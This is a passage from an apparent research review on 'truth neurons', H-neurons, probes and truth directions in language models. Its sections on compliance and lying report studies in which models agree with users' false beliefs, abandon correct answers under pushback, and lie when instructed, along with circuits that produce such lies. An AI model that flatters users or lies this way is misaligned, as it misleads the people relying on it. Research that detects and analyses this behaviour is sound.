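A model can also answer correctly by recalling the right fact, without representing it as true. The knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found seem to help with this kind of recall. Li and colleagues contrast them with truth neurons, which are supposed to help with many questions instead of storing one fact each.

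But even knowledge neurons may not be specifically about knowledge. According to Li and colleagues, *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the knowledge neuron thesis may be an oversimplification, since similar editing also works on linguistic features such as grammar. (Zining Zhu is an author of both papers.) The same caution applies to truth neurons, because a neuron can influence which words a model produces without representing a fact or whether it is true.

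The neurons may instead respond to whether the model recognises a name. Patel and colleagues describe work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found learned features for this in Gemma 2 and could cause or prevent hallucinations by adjusting them. Some H-neurons may have a similar role.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest evidence that signals of this kind can be mistaken for truth. It separates false answers that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from those that don't. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly say that he worked there but wrongly say that he was born there, and it draws on what it has learned about him in both cases. If it has learned nothing about a person, it may just guess a city.

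To separate the two types, the researchers blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a false answer depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, they counted it as an error from association. They then trained detectors to tell each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

| What the detector uses | Errors from association | Other errors |
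|---|---|---|
| Internal activity at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Internal activity at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether its answer is true. But a score of 0.69 is still well above guessing, so some information about truth, or about something that goes along with it, seems to remain even when the model is drawing on learned associations.

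A detector can have a high overall AUROC and still do no better than chance on errors from association. In this dataset, 7,381 of the 8,787 false answers, or 84%, were of the other type. A detector that scored 0.93 on those and 0.50 on errors from association would have an overall AUROC of 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.86. That is higher than the 0.81 Cavus and colleagues got with H-neurons on TriviaQA, although the datasets differ.

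The next step would be to test H-neurons on errors from association alone, because Gao and colleagues don't separate the two types of error and their filter can let in both.

There may also be more than one signal. According to *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), the signal depends mostly on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns within the answer when it doesn't. Given how the two searches choose their questions, truth neurons may mostly reflect the flow from the question, while H-neurons may depend more on patterns within the answer.

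### Compliance

Gao and colleagues base their view that H-neurons reflect a general tendency to comply on an experiment with six models. They multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3, where 0 suppresses the neurons and 1 leaves them unchanged. Three of their tests concern false or doubtful information:

| Test | What the model sees | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | a question that assumes something untrue, such as that cats have feathers | answering without correcting the assumption |
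| Misleading context | a passage with invented information | answering according to the passage |
| User pushback | an unfounded objection to its correct answer | switching to an incorrect answer |

Compliance generally rose with the factor in all three tests. Amplification also tended to make the models follow harmful instructions more often, which is more consistent with a general tendency to comply than with a signal about facts. The average slope across all tests was 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

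The curves did not all rise steadily. On false premises, some models became less compliant at intermediate factors. Gemma-3-4B first gave in to pushback more often as the factor increased, then less often. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may put a model in internal states that did not occur in training.

The experiment supports the idea that H-neurons make a model more compliant, but two of the tests measure compliance imperfectly. In the misleading-context test, the model is told to answer from the passage, so following it may just show good reading comprehension.

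In the pushback test, a model can look compliant because its answers are unstable. Suppose it has an 80% chance of answering correctly each time, whatever the user says. It will then switch from a correct first answer to an incorrect one 20% of the time. If amplification damages the model and cuts its accuracy to 70%, the switching rate rises to 30%, even though the user's pushback still has no effect on its answers. Gao and colleagues don't report amplifying random neurons, which would show how much of the effect comes from such damage. But damage is unlikely to explain why suppressing H-neurons generally made the models less compliant.

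Gao and colleagues also conclude that H-neurons don't simply encode factual errors, but scaling can't establish this because it shows how a neuron affects the output, not what activates it. H-neurons might respond to signs that an answer is wrong and still push the model to give an answer. Or they might make the model treat whatever it reads as true, which would also lead it to accept false premises, misleading passages and unfounded objections.

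The poor transfer between fields that Vaddi and Vaddi found may not count strongly against a general tendency to comply, even though such a tendency should appear in every field. Most of their tasks require the model to choose from a fixed set of answers. A compliant model will choose one whether or not it knows the answer, so compliance may be a poor predictor of which choices are wrong.

A better test would challenge incorrect answers as well as correct ones. If H-neurons promote compliance, amplifying them should make the model change both kinds of answer more often. If they promote false answers, the changes should mostly be from correct to incorrect.

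*Perturbation Probing* (2026) gives an idea of what such a test might find, though it studied other feed-forward neurons. Qwen3.5-2B abandoned 36.7% of its answers under pushback, and suppressing 20 neurons cut this to zero, though the test had only 30 questions. But when the model had to correct a false statement, amplifying the neurons helped and suppressing them did not. The study concludes that these neurons control second-guessing, which can move a model towards the truth or away from it. In Qwen3-4B, suppressing 50 neurons cut the share of abandoned answers from 60% to 16.7%, so the behaviour seems to be spread across more neurons in that model.

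It can be hard to tell a truth signal from a mechanism that controls whether a model agrees with the user, as research on attention heads shows. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the heads that respond to false statements with those that respond to users' false beliefs. The two groups overlapped heavily in all twelve models tested. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B increased how often it agreed with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%.

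Pandey takes this to mean that the heads signal when a statement is wrong, and that the model needs this signal to resist a user but not to judge facts. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) objects that Pandey found the heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably reflect truth rather than the user's opinion. If so, removing a truth signal can make a model more compliant, so a change in compliance alone doesn't show that a component is about compliance.

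### Telling the model to lie

Normally, a model that recognises a true statement also calls it true. An instruction to lie separates the two. A neuron that tracks truth should keep its activation when the model lies, while one that tracks the reply should change. For true-or-false questions, the predictions are:

| Statement | Instruction | Reply | Neuron tracking truth | Neuron tracking the reply "True" | Neuron tracking honesty |
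|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | be honest | "True" | high | high | high |
| true | lie | "False" | high | low | low |
| false | be honest | "False" | low | low | high |
| false | lie | "True" | low | high | low |

No published study seems to have recorded truth neurons or H-neurons in all four cases. The closest experiment used attention heads. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) trained probes to recognise true statements while LLaMA-2-70b-chat was answering honestly and tested them while it was lying. They also did the reverse.

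In the early and middle layers, many probes still worked, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, many became reliably wrong, with accuracy as low as 10%. The researchers suggest that the model estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses the result. Copying the outputs of 46 attention heads in layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into a lying one raised the model's accuracy on scientific facts from about 4% to 83%.

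This result could weaken the case that truth neurons track truth, because they cluster in the middle and later layers. If other models reverse the signal at a similar relative depth, most truth neurons come after the reversal and may track the reply rather than truth. But the result concerns attention heads in a single model, and feed-forward neurons in the same layers may behave differently.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, found that probes could predict the model's "True" or "False" reply under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. They argue that the model keeps its knowledge of the facts when told to lie. However, they trained a separate probe for each instruction, and if the signal flips, a new probe can be trained with reversed weights. To show that the signal stays the same, they would have to test a probe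 trained under one instruction on another without retraining it, as Campbell and colleagues did. They also found individual features that consistently flipped under deceptive instructions. They call this analysis "neuron-level", but the features come from a sparse autoencoder.

The results also show that researchers must check whether a model lies when told to. On simple statements, telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive cut its accuracy from 97% to 10%. Mistral-7B still answered 92% correctly under the same instruction, so an unchanged neuron in that model would prove little.

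An instruction to lie can also affect a neuron. *Representations in Motion* (2026) compared honest answers, successful lies and cases where the model was told to lie but failed to. The failed attempts resembled successful lies along the direction that separates honest answers from lies, so that direction seems to reflect the instruction rather than the answer. A study of neurons would need the same comparison.

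*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that produce lies. When the model is told to lie about the capital of Australia, its intermediate layers already favour "Sydney" or "Melbourne" at the fixed tokens just before its reply. Setting the outputs of feed-forward layers to zero at those tokens, five layers at a time, often made the model tell the truth if the layers were among roughly the first 15.

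This shows that feed-forward layers help produce lies, but it doesn't identify individual neurons, because five layers of this model contain 71,680 of them. The attention results are more specific, since silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to about the model's normal rate of false answers.

Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model for a neuron-level test, because it often follows instructions to lie. Researchers could ask it to pick the wrong option in TruthfulQA and then suppress its 37 truth neurons. If accuracy fell further, the neurons would have been making the true option more likely despite the instruction. If accuracy rose towards 50%, they would have been contributing to the lie, either by identifying the true answer so that the model could avoid it, or by strengthening the false answer it had chosen. Their activations could distinguish these two cases, because a neuron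 that identifies the true answer should respond the same way when the model lies as when it is honest.

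## How do the neurons differ between models, layers and stages of training?

The published counts of truth neurons and H-neurons show no trend with model size, largely because researchers tune the selection separately for each model. The evidence about layers and training is somewhat better. Information about truth is usually easiest to read from the middle layers onwards, and the signal that H-neuron classifiers use is present before a model learns to follow instructions.

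### Counts and model size

From the smallest model to the largest, Li and colleagues selected 35, 114, 655, 37, 181 and 75 truth neurons, with the threshold t set anywhere from 1% to 25%. These counts aren't comparable between models, so the 655 in OLMo-2-7B and the 37 in Llama-3.1-8B don't show that OLMo-2-7B has 18 times as many truth neurons. On each question, a unit has to reach t% of the highest score of any unit of its type, so the count depends on how high the top unit scores. Suppose 500 units in a model each score 0.03 and the top unit scores 0.10. With t at 20%, the cut-off is 0.02 and all 500 pass. If the top unit scored 0.20 instead, the cut-off would be 0.04 and none of the 500 would pass, although they do the same thing in both cases.

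Qwen2.5-3B may have a few extreme units like this, since only 35 units passed even at 1%. Li and colleagues adjusted t by hand until suppression had a noticeable effect, so the counts partly reflect when they stopped. A more informative measure would be how many of each model's top-ranked units must be suppressed to lower accuracy by, say, five points.

For H-neurons, Gao and colleagues give shares rather than counts. Multiplying each share by the number of feed-forward neurons in the model gives a rough count:

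| Model | Feed-forward neurons | H-neurons per thousand | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 348,160 | 0.10 | 35 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 458,752 | 0.35 | 160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 0.02 | 9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1,310,720 | 0.01 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1,333,248 | 0.18 | 240 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,293,760 | 0.01 | 23 |

The smallest shares are heavily rounded, so the count for Llama-3.3-70B could be anywhere from 11 to 34. Even so, the models clearly show no common trend with size. From the smaller to the larger model, the share nearly doubles in Gemma, roughly halves in Llama and falls about 35-fold in Mistral. Gao and colleagues also tuned the strength of the L1 penalty for each model, which directly affects how many neurons are selected. Results for the same model can also differ considerably between studies. Cavus and colleagues found 0.026 H-neurons per thousand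 in Gemma 3 4B, about a quarter of the share Gao and colleagues reported.

Detection shows more sign of a trend with model size, but three pairs of models are only weak evidence that size itself helps. On TriviaQA, the H-neuron classifier was more accurate for the larger model in each family, averaging 82.4% for the three larger models and 75.1% for the three smaller ones. This advantage nearly disappears on NQ-Open (69.0% against 68.5%) and BioASQ (71.9% against 70.8%). It is much larger on questions about invented entities (93.1% against 68.7%), but most of that gap comes from Llama-3.1-8B, whose classifier did worse than guessing there, and in the Mistral family the smaller model did better.

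Gao and colleagues also suggest that larger models are more robust, since amplifying H-neurons increased compliance less in those models. But the amplified neurons made up a smaller share of the larger models, 0.07 per thousand on average versus 0.16 in the smaller ones, which might explain the difference just as well.

Vaddi and Vaddi checked whether H-neuron classifiers lose less accuracy between fields in larger models. The loss did not change steadily with size. It was 0.201 in a model with 3 billion parameters, 0.294 at 3.8 billion, 0.198 at 4 billion, 0.247 at 7 billion and 0.160 at 8 billion. Each model also comes from a different developer, which would make any trend hard to attribute to size.

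Small samples can easily suggest a trend that isn't there. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied 14 small models from six families. Earlier results from four of them had suggested that larger models differ from smaller ones in how attention and feed-forward layers oppose each other along the truth direction, but the effect no longer followed size once ten models had been tested.

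### Model families

Li and colleagues found that suppressing truth neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by similar amounts in models from the same family. They guess that such models learn a common truth mechanism because their training data is similar.

The evidence for this comes from only two pairs of models, Llama and OLMo, and the similarity doesn't extend to accuracy. Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy by 5.65 and 18.84 points in the two Llama models, and by 1.38 and 12.54 points in the two OLMo models. Choosing the threshold by its effect on performance could also have made the effects more alike. Models in a family share not only data but also much of their architecture and their developer's instruction-tuning methods.

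A more direct test would check whether two models in a family have the same truth neurons, but researchers can't do this by comparing neuron numbers. A feed-forward layer adds up its neurons' contributions, so swapping two neurons, along with all their weights, wouldn't change the model's behavior. Training starts from random weights, so nothing makes neuron 4,146 in one model correspond to neuron 4,146 in another. To find counterparts, researchers would have to run both models on the same texts and look for neurons with similar activations.

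Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model, so each neuron keeps the same number. This is why Cavus and colleagues could look for neurons shared by Gemma and MedGemma, and Gao and colleagues could follow H-neurons from a chat model back to its base model.

For each category of facts, Vicidomini found the direction that best separates true from false statements, then measured the angles between the directions for 528 pairs of categories. These angles can be compared between models even though their neuron numbers don't correspond. Agreement between the patterns of angles was positive in all 91 pairs of models and averaged 0.798 after a correction for measurement noise.

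Vicidomini predicted that this agreement came from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. The prediction was wrong, since two models trained from scratch ranked above both distilled families. Models from different families can therefore organise truth in similar ways without imitating the same larger model. The similarity could still come from shared training data, because developers all draw on much the same public text.

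### Where in the model the neurons are

In the models Li and colleagues studied, truth neurons cluster in the middle layers, with a smaller group in later layers. Most other layers have few or none. The researchers note that this matches earlier work on where models represent truth.

The selection rule could produce this pattern by itself, because it applies a single cut-off to all layers. Suppose every layer has 10,000 units whose scores on a question follow a bell curve around zero, and the layers differ only in how widely the scores spread. If the top score anywhere is 0.03 and t is 20%, the cut-off is 0.006:

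| Layer | Standard deviation of the scores | Cut-off in standard deviations | Units that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.001 | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.003 | 2 | 228 |
| Late | 0.002 | 3 | 13 |

The middle layer seems to contain nearly all the truth neurons, although its scores are no different from those of the other layers relative to its own scale. The numbers are invented to give this result, and Li and colleagues don't report the typical size of scores in each layer. They could test this explanation by setting a separate cut-off for each layer. They could also run the same search on a task unrelated to truth, since neurons for choosing between any two lettered options might cluster in the same places.

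CETT, the contribution measure used to find H-neurons, partly avoids the problem because it divides each neuron's contribution by the output of that neuron's layer. But there is little evidence about which layers H-neurons are in. The three that Gemma and MedGemma share are in layers 16, 26 and 29 of 34. Three randomly chosen layers would all be layer 16 or later about one time in six, so this is only weak evidence of the same pattern.

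Probes, which don't depend on an attribution threshold, also support the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's truth direction worked best at layer 16 of 28. However, the layer where truth is easiest to read isn't necessarily the one where feed-forward neurons contribute most to it. Across the 14 models, attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers to the truth direction at its most readable point, and one layer later the feed-forward contribution opposed it. Some of the truth neurons in the middle layers may therefore be attention units, which Li and colleagues don't count separately.

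### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions and chat. To find out which stage produces H-neurons, Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on six chat models, without retraining, to the matching base models. They ended each prompt with "Answer:" and cut the output at the first line break, because a base model would otherwise keep writing.

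The classifiers did better than guessing in all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ. In the two Mistral models, the AUROC on TriviaQA was above 0.86. The information the classifiers use must therefore exist by the end of pretraining. The test does not show whether H-neurons are special at that stage, because Gao and colleagues compare the results with guessing and not with random neurons, which also carry some of the signal.

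They also measured how much instruction tuning changes H-neurons. For each neuron, they compared its output vector, and one of the two vectors it reads with, before and after tuning:

change = 1 − cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors.

All neurons were ranked from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least) by the average of the two changes, after both were put on a common scale. A random set of neurons would have an average rank of about 0.5. H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. So H-neurons changed unusually little in Mistral-Small, but an average just above 0.58 shows only a fairly weak tendency to change less than other neurons.

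Part of this stability may come from the size of the neurons' weights, because the same sideways movement turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. A movement of 0.1 produces a measured change of 0.0050 in a vector of length 1, but only 0.0012 in a vector of length 2. The search for H-neurons favours large contributions, and so probably long output vectors, which would rank as more stable for this reason alone. A fair control would use neurons with equally long vectors. The measure also leaves out the gate vector, so tuning could change when a neuron switches on without affecting its rank.

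Gao and colleagues attribute H-neurons to pretraining, which teaches a model to continue any text fluently, whether or not it knows the relevant facts, and so teaches it to guess. This fits their view that H-neurons promote compliance, but their experiment compares only finished models, so it can't show when in pretraining the neurons took on this role. Li and colleagues searched only instruction-tuned models, so it isn't known whether truth neurons originate in pretraining at all.

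### Why a model would learn to represent truth

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in both true and false sentences. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that tracking truth helps with this because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After a claim that the Moon landing was a hoax, for example, a model predicts the following text better if it assigns a higher probability to other false claims.

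The evidence from real text is indirect. In 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2% of events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so the crash in "The plane did not crash" would count as certainly false even if the sentence is true.

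The main experiment uses artificial data. Each example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the model has memorised the facts, recognising whether the first pair is true improves its prediction of the last attribute by about

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

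Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with ρ at 0.99. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that point it still confidently predicted the correct last attribute after a false first pair, even though the answer was then random. A linear probe could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and the model began to lower its confidence after a false pair at around the same time. This order makes sense, because a model can't recognise a false pair before it has memorised the fact. Memorising also brings a larger gain, saving nearly 9 bits per attribute here, about a hundred times as much as tracking truth.

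The model detects a false pair by cancellation. "France" adds a vector that points towards "Paris", and the attribute that follows adds roughly the opposite of its own vector. If the attribute is "Paris", the two nearly cancel, but if it is "Rome", both remain and the residual stream is longer. Suppose the stream has a length of 1.5 after a true pair and 2.5 after a false one. The normalisation step divides by this length, so a score of 6 for the next attribute becomes 4.0 after the true pair and 2.4 after the false one, and the prediction is less confident after the false pair. A component that was 1 in both cases becomes 0.67 after the true pair and 0.40 after the false one, and a probe can read this difference.

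This model has no feed-forward layers, so it has no neurons in the sense used here. A truth direction can arise without truth neurons, so finding one in a large model isn't evidence that the model has such neurons. "True" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data, so a popular misconception could count as true.

### Checks in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with small transformers that do have feed-forward layers, using sentences from CounterFact. Memorisation again came before the truth encoding. The sentences were still paired so that both were true or both were false, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary text has the same effect.

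In a test of Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text, the correct answer to a question about a person's language was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences about people's languages than after two true ones. The model seems to use the truth of earlier statements to predict later ones, as the hypothesis requires, though it might just be copying a pattern of wrong answers.

The best evidence on timing comes from Pythia-6.9B, whose developers saved copies throughout training. At each stage, Ravfogel and colleagues measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true:

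| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 (end) | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see only faint signs of the two phases here. By step 20,000, memorisation had reached 75% of its final level, and the probe had gained 77% of its final advantage over guessing. These two measures mostly rose together. The researchers suggest that this is because a real model is continually trained on new facts, so it is still memorising some while it learns to judge whether others are true. They also found no sign that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one of several possible ones.

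Researchers could use the same saved copies to find out when truth neurons and H-neurons emerge during training. Each neuron keeps the same number throughout a training run, so they could identify the neurons in the finished model and trace them back through the earlier copies. Nobody seems to have done this.

### Reasoning models and the strongest models

Published searches for truth neurons cover models of up to 13 billion parameters, and those for H-neurons cover models of up to 70 billion. No published result covers the strongest models of 2026. *NeuReasoner* (2026) comes closest to a newer test. It links neurons to reasoning failures in six models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Small networks monitor these neurons and trigger a correction when they detect a failure, which improved performance by up to 27%. But the gain is weak evidence about truth neurons, because the failures include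 getting stuck in loops and overthinking as well as calculation errors, and the models also had to learn how to correct themselves.

Vaddi and Vaddi asked their five models to think step by step and then repeated the search for H-neurons, which gives a small hint of what reasoning might change. The instruction changed the model's responses in 24 of the 30 combinations of model and field. Detection improved in 18 of these and got worse in six. On general knowledge, the AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.995 in Mistral-7B but fell from 0.805 to 0.698 in Llama-3.1-8B.

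The number of H-neurons for general knowledge also fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-4B and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that step-by-step reasoning moves the signal to different neurons. That may be true, but they chose the penalty strength separately for each classifier, from values spaced a factor of ten apart. Moving from one value to the next can change the count a lot even if the signal stays in the same neurons.

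## What do neurons add to what probes and truth directions show?

Neurons give researchers a specific part of the model to switch off or trace, which a truth direction does not. They don't clearly improve detection, and evidence that truth directions work across subjects doesn't show that individual neurons do. No published study seems to have tested whether truth neurons push the residual stream along a known truth direction, although the calculation is simple.

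### From true and false statements to a direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and recorded the residual stream of LLaMA-2 models at the end of each. To choose that position, they copied the stream from a run with a true statement ("Toronto" instead of "Chicago") into a run with the false one, one token and layer at a time. Copying it at the end of the statement moved the model's output towards "TRUE", so the stream there probably carries information about the whole statement.

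Their truth direction is a difference of averages:

d = average stream after true statements − average stream after false statements.

A new statement with residual stream x gets the score x · d and is classified as true if the score is high. Logistic regression, the kind of probe described earlier, also gives a direction, because its weights form a vector.

Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", recognised correct Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. The two kinds of comparison separated true from false in opposite directions in the 13-billion model, and these directions aligned only in the 70-billion model.

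Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were just picking out likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, though it makes the statement false. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on datasets of such statements, so the truth probes must use something else. But the statements were all uncontroversial, so the test can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

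To find out whether the model uses the direction, they added d to the stream after false statements and subtracted it after true ones. They measured the effect on the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". If the gap averages −0.6 after false statements and +0.6 after true ones, and adding d raises the first figure to +0.42, the intervention has covered 1.02 of the 1.20 between them, for a score of 0.85. These are the scores for the 13-billion model on Spanish translations:

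| Data used to find the direction | Method | False made to look true | True made to look false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first two directions classify Spanish translations about equally well, but the model's answers depend far more on the second. Neurons show the same gap between prediction and control. The experiment is a stronger test of control than any on truth neurons because its intervention works both ways, while Li and colleagues only suppressed their neurons. It is weaker evidence that the effect is specific to truth, since a direction for likely text also had a large effect, perhaps because true translations are nearly always the likely ones.

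### Steering, negation and the model's own errors

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li, Patel and colleagues (not the Li of *Truth Neurons*) trained linear probes on attention heads and shifted the heads' outputs towards the truthful side as the model generated its answer. A head outputs many numbers, so each shift follows a direction inside one component, which is larger than a neuron but smaller than the whole residual stream. Marks and Tegmark note that they went further by testing their interventions on a different kind of statement from the one used to find the direction.

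Negation was a known problem for probes, as Herrmann and Levinstein had found. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024): truth occupies two dimensions. One direction, t_G, separates true from false in every statement. The other, t_P, does so in affirmative statements and flips in negated ones. The direction a probe finds is then

t_G + t_P for affirmative statements, and t_G − t_P for negated ones.

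With t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5), a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction (1, 1.5):

| Statement | Position in the two dimensions | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 |
| Negated, true | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 |

The probe gets every negated statement backwards, although the first number alone would classify all four statements correctly. Vicidomini measured nearly the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

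In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes to predict errors in a model's own answers, and these probes transferred poorly between tasks. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, distinguish predicting such errors from judging the truth of a statement that the model reads. H-neurons are closer to the error probes, so we can infer little about them from the good transfer of a direction for city statements.

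### Layers, instructions and counting

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

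This seems to happen because the relative importance of the two directions changes across layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing. A neuron in an early layer that predicts truth in affirmative statements could easily predict falsehood in negated ones.

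*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe. It tested models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B on six topics, training probes on affirmative statements and testing them on negated versions of the same facts. According to Poulis and colleagues, truth directions transferred well to simple logical changes such as negation but less well to MMLU and TriviaQA.

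Even an instruction can change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the new direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the old one in many layers. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma found that the directions with and without added context were roughly at right angles in the early layers of four models and converged in the middle layers.

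Poulis and colleagues also varied what a model must do to judge a statement. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" transferred well to facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. But a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on the same kind of statement about five cities. A probe trained directly on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the stream did contain information about their truth.

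The statements here are all about city locations, but some take more work to judge than others. A drop in transfer between two benchmarks may therefore reflect a difference in difficulty rather than subject. The researchers didn't check how well the models themselves judged the counting statements, which also get longer as they get harder.

Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues, in *Truth as a Trajectory*, argue more broadly that probes of a single layer learn surface patterns in the wording, and they propose following the residual stream through all the layers. Vicidomini found little benefit from this on simple facts, where using every layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with the best single layer.

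### Five kinds of truth

The broadest test across kinds of truth is by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They wrote true and false statements of four kinds and adapted a fifth set from ETHICS:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | a triangle has three sides |
| Empirical fact | water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logic | if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
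| Fiction | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethics | telling a jury the correct information |

In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind of truth worked well on the other four. They did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when a model changed its answer to please a user who claimed to be an expert. Post-training seems to make this worse. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on such answers in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version.

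They also scored about 0.55 when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. The labels in that test count a true statement as a lie, because the user expects a false one. A perfect detector of factual truth would score close to 0 there, so a failure to detect facts doesn't fully explain the 0.55. The probes may be responding to a mixture of factual truth and what the user expects.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, and it did well on each of them. They conclude that general truth directions exist, and that training on one dataset often fails to find them. But a probe can also get this result by combining unrelated signals. If true and false geography statements differ only along the first of two axes, and true and false medical statements only along the second, the direction (1, 1) separates true from false in both subjects, although nothing in the model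 represents truth in general. A better test of generality would be to train on all but one dataset and test on the one left out.

Ying and colleagues also found several general directions at right angles to each other. They trained a probe to find one direction, removed that direction from the data, and repeated the process. The first five directions all had high accuracy across the datasets, so this model has no unique truth direction, just as there seems to be no unique list of H-neurons.

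Their measure of similarity between probes is also useful. The ordinary cosine (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles) gives every dimension equal weight, even if the data hardly vary along some of them. Ying and colleagues weight by the variation instead:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the probes' directions and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the test data. Take a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1), with a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The ordinary cosine is 0, but the weighted one is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The two probes look unrelated and yet mostly agree.

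The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because the weighted measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe that agrees with a good probe for the new dataset will also do well there. But the result does show that probes may agree in practice even when their directions are at right angles. Other researchers have taken such right angles as evidence against a shared truth signal.

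### When the definition of truth changes

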